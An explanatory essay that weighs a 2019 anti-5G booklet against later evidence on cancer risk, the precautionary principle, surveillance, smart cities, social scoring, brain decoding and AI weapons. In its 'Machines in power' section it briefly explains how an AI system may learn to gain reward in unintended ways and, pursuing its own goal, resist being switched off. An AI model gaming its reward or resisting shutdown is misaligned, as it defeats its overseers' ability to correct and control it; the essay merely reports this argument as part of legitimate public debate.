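| Masts and broadcast transmitters | Leukaemia in children | 0.93 (0.85–1.03) | Moderate |

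The main weakness of the phone figures is that they compare people who had ever used a mobile phone with people who never had. This groups occasional callers with people who talk for hours a day, which can hide a risk confined to heavy users. Karipidis and colleagues also looked at years of use and number of calls, and again found no significant increase. As a separate check, they looked at cancer registries, which do not show the clear rise in gliomas that would be expected by now if phones caused as many as some earlier studies implied.

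Seven critics, including Frank and Moskowitz and several long-standing opponents of the current limits, argue in *The Systematic Review on RF-EMF Exposure and Cancer by Karipidis et al.* that "serious flaws" undermine the review's conclusions. The review does leave gaps. Its figure for children and phones rests on three studies, and hardly any of the participants could have used 5G.

In *Personal radio use and risk of cancers among police officers*, published in November 2025, Di Gravio, Elliott and Muller combined official call records with questionnaires for 48,457 British police officers and staff. This avoids a common problem, people's poor memory of their own calls. Over a median of 11 years, the researchers recorded 1,502 cancers and found no association with radio use. Only 146 of the cancers were in the head, neck or central nervous system, so the study could have missed a small increase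 in those cancers.

### Cancer in rats

The animal evidence offers Thiede more support. In 2018, the year of the booklet, the US National Toxicology Program (NTP) published two-year experiments that exposed rats and mice to the signals of second- and third-generation phones. According to *Evaluation of the genotoxicity of cell phone radiofrequency radiation*, the NTP found "clear evidence" of cancer in male rats, based on malignant schwannomas (tumours of the tissue around nerves) in the heart. It also linked gliomas in male rats to the exposure. The results for female rats and for mice were equivocal.

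The NTP result is hard to apply to people for several reasons. According to *Controversy in Electromagnetic Safety*, the rats absorbed up to 6 watts per kilogram over the whole body, 75 times the human limit. The exposed males also lived longer, which gave them more time to develop tumours of old age. At the highest dose, 68 per cent survived to the end of the study, against 28 per cent of the unexposed males. No unexposed male had either tumour, although about 2 per cent of such rats usually get gliomas, and this made the difference between the groups look larger.

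The objection about extreme doses is weaker against a study by the Ramazzini Institute in Italy, also published in 2018. Its researchers exposed rats to a signal like that of a base station, at 5, 25 or 50 volts per metre, from before birth until natural death. Males exposed to 50 volts per metre, slightly below the German limit for that frequency, had significantly more heart schwannomas. The researchers found no significant increase at 5 volts per metre, the level in Thiede's imaginary street.

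The WHO's reviewers of animal studies took these experiments seriously. In *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, Mevissen, Ducray and colleagues (2025) assessed 52 studies, 20 of them long-term cancer tests. They found little or no evidence of an effect in most organs, but rated the evidence of an effect as high certainty for gliomas and heart schwannomas in male rats. They noted that IARC had been concerned about the same tumour types in people. They also warned that nobody knows which measure of dose to use when estimating human risk from such results.

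The BfS rejected the high ratings. In its *Spotlight on "Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer"* (2025), the office objects that Mevissen and colleagues inferred an effect on an organ as soon as one experiment was significant, whatever the others showed. For one liver tumour they reported moderate certainty, although only one of 16 studies had found an increase. The more experiments and organs researchers examine, the more often chance alone will produce a significant result. The BfS does accept that there are some indications of harm in rats at very high exposures. Its table of results also includes a 2015 experiment by Lerchl and colleagues, in which fields below the human limits promoted tumours in mice already treated with a carcinogen. Critics of 5G use this experiment as evidence, although Lerchl is one of the technology's best-known German defenders.

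The BfS was waiting for researchers in Japan and Korea to repeat part of the NTP study, and the results came in January 2026. Imaida, Kawabe and colleagues (2026), in *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity*, exposed male rats of the same strain as in the NTP study to 4 watts per kilogram for more than 18 hours a day over two years. They chose a lower dose than the NTP's maximum because 6 watts per kilogram had warmed the animals. One of the 68 exposed rats developed a heart schwannoma, as did one of 70 in each of the two unexposed groups. There was one glioma among the exposed rats and two among the 140 unexposed rats. Tests for DNA damage were negative, and the Korean team also reported no cancer effect.

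These results weaken the NTP finding but do not refute it. If exposure raised the rate of a rare tumour from 1 to 4 per cent, there would still be roughly a one in four chance of seeing one case or none in a group of 68 rats. The two teams had planned to combine their data for this reason, but neither paper explains what happened to the plan. *Systematic Review Pointing to Cancer Risk Downloaded Some 28,000 Times in 2025* (2026), published by Microwave News, a newsletter sympathetic to the critics, reports that the Japanese team dropped a planned group at 6 watts per kilogram and that at least four exposed rats in Korea died early for unknown reasons.

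### Why people and rats seem to disagree

The two WHO reviews differ partly because they address different questions, so both findings could be correct. In animal cancer tests, researchers use high doses to find out whether harm is possible at all. In human studies, they look for harm at the doses people actually receive. Those doses reach mainly the side of the head, whereas the rats absorbed energy throughout their bodies.

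The reviewers also combined evidence differently. Karipidis and colleagues averaged across studies, so a single positive result had little effect on the outcome. Mevissen and colleagues thought the experiments too dissimilar to average and gave great weight to the positive ones. They were also impressed by the match between tumours in rats and people, which looks weaker now than it did in 2011. Acoustic neuromas in people are schwannomas, like the tumours in rats, but the pooled relative risk for phone users is now 1.03.

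None of these sources is entirely neutral. BfS staff helped write the review of human studies, so the office declined to assess it. Karipidis is vice-chair of ICNIRP, whose main sponsor, according to Microwave News, is the BfS. Mevissen told a Swiss journalist that the WHO had tried to manipulate her team's work.

The official positions have changed less than the evidence. In 2021 the SSK saw no robust indication of health risks below the German limits and considered the limits sufficient. IARC's advisers made a new assessment a high priority in 2019, but Imaida and colleagues were still citing the 2011 classification in January 2026. The WHO is preparing a general assessment. A task group will weigh all the commissioned reviews for it, according to *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields and the World Health Organization's programme*. In September 2026 the US government opened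 an inquiry to "identify gaps in our knowledge", according to IFLScience's *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation* (2026).

### What precaution requires

Thiede's ethical argument does not depend on proof of harm. He told Rath-Sangkhakorn he was worried that nobody had proved 5G harmless. He also said that the precautionary principle, "actually" laid down in the EU, forbids experiments on the population. In the lecture he cites Article 191 of the EU treaty, which bases environmental policy on precaution and prevention.

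The article does not contain the ban he describes, and it requires the EU to consider the available scientific data and the costs and benefits of acting or not acting. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, precautionary measures should be proportionate and open to revision, and EU judges have ruled that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough to justify them. The precautionary principle allows a government to act before it has proof, but does not specify what it should do.

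Thiede has a stronger case when he attacks Arunas Vinciunas, a senior official in the EU health commissioner's office, who called applying the precautionary principle to mobile technology "too drastic a measure". The principle requires proportionate action, so it can hardly be too drastic, though a moratorium may be. Thiede also cites the European Environment Agency's report on early warnings that governments ignored. The agency chose those cases because the warnings had proved right, which limits what they show about 5G. However, the report's 2013 sequel examined 88 alleged false alarms and found that only four were false.

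Nobody can meet the demand for proof of harmlessness, because a study can only make a harmful effect of a given size less likely. The interval for masts and childhood leukaemia ends at 1.03, so an increase of more than 3 per cent would fit the data poorly. For masts and childhood brain tumours it ends at 1.29, so the data are compatible with an increase of up to 29 per cent. More research could lower both figures but could never rule out every possible increase. The 4G that Thiede recommended to farmers would also fail his standard.

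There are less drastic precautions than halting 5G. Schools can connect desktop computers by cable, landlords can offer tenants meters without radio, and anyone who makes long calls can use a headset. The SSK wants inspectors to be able to check that the software limiting the power of steerable antennas works. Switzerland goes further and caps the field from a mast at 4 to 6 volts per metre in places such as homes and schools, about a tenth of the general limit, and it still has 5G. But if a strict cap leaves an area with poor reception, phones there transmit at higher power next to people's heads.

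## Does the gigabit society cost people their freedom?

Much as Thiede feared, people in Germany have lost a good deal of privacy to digital technology, mostly through apps, websites and connected cars that work well on 4G. He also predicted a new kind of totalitarianism. The record in Europe on that is mixed, since lawmakers and judges have banned some of the things he thought inevitable and allowed others.

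The booklet's third part has "self-incurred immaturity" in its title. Kant wrote in 1784 that immaturity is the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance, and that people are to blame for it when they lack courage rather than intelligence. Thiede also blamed people when he told Rath-Sangkhakorn that the masses were sleeping through their chance to rise up against "technological enslavement", because they had been manipulated and bribed with the magical possibilities of the latest technology. But in the Gießen lecture he describes firms and intelligence services that spy on users without their knowledge and against their will, and users are not to blame for that. Each account fits some people. A shopper who installs a supermarket's loyalty app has traded data for discounts, while a tenant often has no say over the heat meter.

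### From the network to the profile

Thiede says in the lecture that the wonderful possibility of networking turns into a "Fangnetz", a net for catching people, but he doesn't explain in much detail how this happens. Peter Hensinger, a diagnose:funk campaigner whose booklet on smartphones Thiede cites, explains it more fully in *Dortmund auf dem Weg zur SmartCity* (2019), a talk to trade unionists and activists. He says that meters, cars, phones and household devices supply data about everything residents do. According to Hensinger, algorithms then combine the data into a "digital twin" of each person, which companies and the state use to steer behaviour.

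The first step is well documented. Thiede cites a February 2019 report that 17,000 Android apps were monitoring users without permission. He also cites an EU rule on reading heat meters remotely, the German version of which gives landlords until the end of 2026 to replace most of the older meters. Cars have turned out to be worse for privacy than meters. In December 2024, *Der Spiegel* and the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, revealed that a Volkswagen subsidiary had left data from about 800,000 electric cars unprotected online. In many cases, the data included where the owners had parked.

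Companies also combine data on a large scale. Hensinger reports that the data broker Acxiom held profiles of 44 million people in Germany, sorted into 14 main groups with labels such as "single parent & low status". He also counted 148 trackers on the website of the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* and 86 on that of the left-wing *taz*. In 2024 a broker gave journalists at netzpolitik.org and Bavarian public radio a free sample of 3.6 billion location records from phones in Germany. The journalists could use it to follow individuals from home to work.

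Hensinger goes beyond this evidence when he describes a young gay man who applies for a job with Caritas, the Catholic welfare organisation. The man has ordered a book about AIDS and taken his phone to a Pride parade, so the personnel manager already has his digital twin and does not invite him to an interview. Hensinger presents this as already happening but names no employer who has bought such a file, and using one in this way would be illegal. An advertising category is a guess about a group of people and is often wrong. Still, it is alarming that somebody could assemble such a file, as the location records show.

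The evidence for steering is weaker still. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017 that women were about 50 per cent more likely to buy from a beauty retailer after seeing an advertisement matched to their level of extraversion. The campaign reached more than three million people and led to 390 purchases. A small effect can matter in a close election, but it is much weaker than the control Hensinger describes.

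Thiede has a better argument when he quotes the journalist Heribert Prantl, who thought surveillance makes people conform even when nobody is watching, because they can no longer be sure of being left alone. Some evidence supports this. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that Wikipedia readers looked up terrorism-related articles markedly less often after Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American surveillance in 2013.

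### What 5G adds

Thiede quotes Gutbier, of diagnose:funk, as saying that 5G brings a gigantic surveillance structure, and that the aim is to know in real time where every citizen is and what he is doing. Hensinger uses almost the same sentence about the smart city, so the two statements count as a single accusation.

5G can indeed locate a phone more precisely. A network always knows which cell a phone is using. A cell with a radius of one kilometre covers about 3 square kilometres, while a small cell with a radius of 100 metres covers about 0.03, a hundredth of the area. The network can also measure how long a signal takes to arrive. The finest difference in distance it can easily distinguish is roughly

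Δd ≈ c/B

where c is the speed of light and B the width of the frequency band. A band 20 megahertz wide gives about 15 metres and one of 100 megahertz about 3 metres, though reflections from buildings often spoil the result.

But a phone with satellite positioning can already determine its position to within a few metres, and apps can send that position over any network. The owner can switch that function off but cannot stop the operator from locating a phone that is switched on, so the extra precision of 5G benefits operators and any authority entitled to their data. That precision also depends on small cells or wide frequency bands being in use nearby, and German operators have put most of their 5G antennas on existing masts.

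5G protects people's privacy better than 4G in one respect. A 4G phone sometimes has to transmit its permanent subscriber number unencrypted. Police forces exploit this with IMSI catchers, which are fake base stations that collect the numbers of all the phones nearby. A 5G phone can encrypt the number so that only its own operator can read it. In May 2019 the EU's counter-terrorism coordinator warned that the police could lose an important tool. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the authorities wanted 5G to watch everyone.

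The protection has gaps. It does not work where a 5G antenna still relies on a 4G core network, and an attacker can try to force a phone back onto an older standard. The operator still knows who the customer is, and since 2021 German law has required operators to help investigators use IMSI catchers, which reverses some of the small gain in privacy.

### The "post-voting society"

Hensinger's most serious charge concerns a federal government brochure, the *Smart City Charta*. He quoted a passage headed "Post-Voting Society", according to which elections are less necessary because "we" know exactly what people do and want, and behavioural data can replace democracy as society's feedback system. He told his audience that the rulers dream of this, and he called it totalitarian planning.

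The passage does appear on page 43 of the *Smart City Charta* (2017), published by BBSR, the federal institute for research on building and cities. But it comes from a report of a talk by Roope Mokka, the founder of a Finnish think tank, who listed six "visions or disruptions" that an invisible, all-pervading internet might bring. On the next page, Mokka says cities should develop smart technology primarily for purposes such as climate targets, citizens' autonomy and democracy. Hensinger doesn't mention Mokka or this conclusion.

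The Charter itself takes up only the first pages of the volume, and its guidelines contradict the charge. Under them, algorithms may not replace elected bodies or personal responsibility, and authorities must disclose the criteria for automated decisions. A smart city should not violate people's freedoms through surveillance, and nobody should have to use digital services. Hensinger's mistake is understandable, because the whole volume is called *Smart City Charta*. The publisher's web page, BBSR's *Smart City Charter*, presents the longer volume as documentation of the dialogue that produced the Charter. A later edition, BBSR's *Smart City Charta* (2021), keeps the rule about algorithms but no longer lists the talks in its table of contents.

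Hensinger could have cited better evidence from a few pages away. A working group recommended assessing what municipal budgets might gain from selling public data. Katharina Schüller, a statistician who had studied the subject for the government, explained that forecasting with large amounts of data may require records "at the level of the individual citizen". She also discussed using data to influence future events. A city that followed the advice would still hold elections, but it would know much more about its residents. The guidelines meant to restrain it are only recommendations, so residents cannot enforce them in court.

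Another of Mokka's six visions is closer to Thiede's idea of immaturity. In the "post-choice society", artificial intelligence chooses for people, so they never have to decide which bus or train to take. Few commuters would mind that, but the philosopher Eduard Kaeser, whom Thiede quotes in the lecture, worries about what happens when well-meaning technologists extend the principle. He calls the result the "greatest conceivable" despotism, Kant's phrase for a government that treats its subjects like children.

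German cities have actually built much tamer systems. The federal government began a ten-year programme of smart-city model projects in 2019, guided by the Charter. Bundestag (2024), a parliamentary paper, mentions digital tools for coping with climate change, better transport and livelier town centres, along with urban data platforms. The examples in Koordinierungs- und Transferstelle Modellprojekte Smart Cities' *Smarte Lösungen für raumplanerische Aufgaben* (2026) include a network of climate sensors in Mannheim and energy management in Osnabrück's public buildings. The programme's coordinating office chose these examples, so they are hardly a fair sample. Still, climate sensors are very different from the street lamp that the privacy group Digitalcourage described in its 2018 speech awarding the smart city a negative prize. That lamp had a camera, a number-plate reader and a microphone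 to detect shots.

### Social credit and face recognition

Thiede expected the worst from China. He describes plans there for a "Schufa for all situations in life" (Schufa is Germany's main credit bureau). He also says, without giving a source, that digital profiles of good conduct already exist in South Korea. Hensinger's Korean example is Songdo, a planned city where sensors feed a central computer, but the newspaper passage he quotes is about running services efficiently and does not mention rating people's conduct.

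China had still not introduced a single national score by late 2026, although Hensinger and many others had expected one in 2020. The social credit system is a collection of company ratings, official blacklists and local schemes. People who defy a court judgment, usually over a debt, may be unable to buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Some towns have awarded points for good behaviour, often with little effect on people who ignored them. Thiede came closer to the truth in a footnote, where he quotes a description of China as on its way to a digitally perfected police state. In Xinjiang the police combined data from checkpoints, phones and cameras, without a citizen score, to pick out people for investigation, many of whom ended up in detention camps.

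Thiede thinks that anyone who calls the same development unthinkable in Europe overlooks China's ambitions and his own law that whatever can be made will be made. Since February 2025, however, the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to disadvantages in an unrelated area of life. Hensinger quotes a worry from an economics journal that legal protection loses its effect once people voluntarily agree to have their data linked, but the ban contains no exception for consent.

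The AI Act is less strict about face recognition. It prohibits the police from using it live in public, with exceptions for missing persons, imminent threats to life and suspects in serious crimes. In July 2025 police in Frankfurt began using live face recognition around the main station under these exceptions. That year Hungary's parliament allowed the police to identify people at banned Pride marches from camera images, which many lawyers thought violated EU law.

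Hensinger quotes a more careful version of Thiede's law from the media professor Ralf Lankau, who writes that any technology that can be used for surveillance will be, unless restrictions and bans prevent it. With that proviso the law is plausible, though even a ban may fail. During the pandemic, restaurant guests in Germany registered with the Luca app, and their data could legally be used only to trace infections. In late 2021, investigators in Mainz obtained the data anyway to find witnesses to a fatal fall. They apologised after journalists reported it.

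### Reading the brain

The stated subject of the third part's first chapter is surveillance "as far as the brain scan". In the lecture Thiede quotes Angela Merkel, then chancellor, who asked whether people would want a world where everyone's thoughts could be read, and whether she would still be the same person with a chip in her brain.

Researchers have made real progress since. In 2023 a team in Texas recovered the gist of stories that volunteers were listening to or silently telling themselves. The volunteers first had to spend about 16 hours in a brain scanner while the software learned their individual patterns, and they could defeat it by thinking of something else. In 2025 a team at Stanford used electrodes implanted in people with severe paralysis to decode their inner speech with up to 74 per cent accuracy. To protect private thoughts, the team made the system start decoding only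 after the participant imagined a nonsense phrase.

Neither method works on a passer-by, and a faster phone network would not change that. The more immediate danger is consumer headbands and earphones that record cruder signals, such as attention or tiredness. Employers might well want this data, although the AI Act bans most systems that infer employees' emotions from such signals.

### Machines in power

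The booklet's next chapter is about whether machines and robots will take power, which Thiede approaches in the lecture through the arms race. He fears that competition in AI weapons could produce a "superintelligence" no longer interested in the welfare of humanity, and that with real-time mobile networks a person or machine may have to decide on a nuclear first strike within a second. He contrasts this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, when, he says, such decisions still passed through the human heart. Petrov was the officer on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when the system reported American missiles, and he correctly judged it a false alarm.

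Petrov later explained that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he relied on reasoning too. He could not have launched anything himself, and Thiede's phrase "averting a war at the last second" is too strong. But the example does show the value of a person who can doubt the machine and has time to do so. The few hundredths of a second that 5G saves make little difference to that time, because an intercontinental missile is in the air for about half an hour. Thiede wanted humans to keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that they should, though only in a declaration.

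Thiede also repeats a rumour, which he marks as hearsay, that the US military is secretly building "SkyNet", a gigantic armed computer system connected by 5G. His only source is pravda-tv.com, a German-language website known for conspiracy theories. Skynet is also the name of the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Two sentences later, Thiede writes that nobody needs conspiracy theories to see the trap closing. He overlooked a real programme of that name, in which the US intelligence agency NSA searched Pakistani phone records for suspected couriers, and which would have suited his argument about surveillance much better.

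Thiede's worry about autonomous weapons was sound. He noted that representatives of more than 75 countries had met in Geneva in August 2018 without a constructive result. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks, and the Geneva group had until 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. The group decides by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement, and no treaty banning such weapons is in force. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch because jamming has cut their radio link, whereas Thiede imagined that total connection would make weapons autonomous.

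Thiede based his warning about superintelligence mainly on remarks attributed to Elon Musk, which he took from the opening page of a popular book. He could cite better authorities today. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, joined the heads of several leading AI companies in signing a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers still disagree about how likely a loss of control is, but the concern is no longer eccentric, and AI systems have become far more capable since 2019.

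Thiede says the technology tends to make itself independent, and he sees an echo of the Tower of Babel. The technical argument is different and begins with training. Developers reward a system for results they can measure, and it may learn to get the reward in ways they didn't intend. If it is capable enough and pursues a goal of its own, it has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not reach the goal afterwards. This argument doesn't depend on human arrogance, and engineers can look for evidence against it.

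### Conscience, cyborgs and dignity

Thiede thinks a machine could only simulate having a conscience to restrain it. He takes his concept of a person from the Catholic theologian Karl Rahner, who held that a person possesses himself in a knowing and free relation to the whole of reality. For Thiede this includes the unconscious and an awareness of God, since people can deny the idea of God but cannot avoid taking some attitude to the limits of life. He argues that conscience in the deeper sense requires all of this. When Bishop Bedford-Strohm asks whether to baptise a robot that requests it, Thiede therefore thinks the answer is obviously no.

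The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are theological. Thiede acknowledges that scientists and philosophers disagree about whether AI could ever become conscious. Elsewhere in the lecture, he agrees with the neurologist Todd Feinberg and treats it as certain that humanity will never attribute consciousness to even the most advanced computer. But in an American survey published in 2024, two thirds of respondents thought that ChatGPT might have some degree of experience. Even if they are mistaken, the forecast was about what people would believe, and it has failed.

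For safety, the difference between a real and a simulated conscience matters less than Thiede suggests. A system that reliably imitated a good conscience would be safe to live with, and a drone without an inner life can still kill the wrong person. The difference does matter for blame. Thiede supposes that God will judge the people who shared responsibility for the machines, not the machines themselves. The Smart City Charter takes much the same position without theology, ruling that algorithms must not take over anyone's responsibility. Kant counted a pastor who acts as one's conscience among the comforts of immaturity, and a machine in that role would fit his description even better.

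In the last chapter of the third part, Thiede writes that human dignity is in danger when progress overtakes humanity. In the lecture he objects to the cyborg, a mixture of human and machine, and mentions an association of German cyborgs founded in Berlin in 2013. He believes that people have dignity because God created them, so anyone who hopes to gain it through technical improvement devalues human beings as they are. This is a fair criticism of those who regard the unimproved as inferior, but it does not apply to a deaf woman with a cochlear implant, and Thiede does not say where healing ends and self-optimisation begins. He also writes in a footnote that neither sin nor natural suffering reduces the basic dignity of a person made in God's image. If so, an implant cannot reduce it either, and the danger is that other people will respect it less.

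German courts can protect that respect. Thiede complained in 2019 that a proposed charter of digital rights for the EU was not binding, and he expected more from Christian resistance. But the Federal Constitutional Court had been deriving limits on data collection from human dignity and personal freedom since its 1983 census judgment. In February 2023 it struck down a Hamburg law that let the police use software to search for connections across their databases, and ordered Hesse to tighten a similar one. The judges objected that such software could give the police a nearly complete profile of a person, even someone who had done nothing to attract suspicion.
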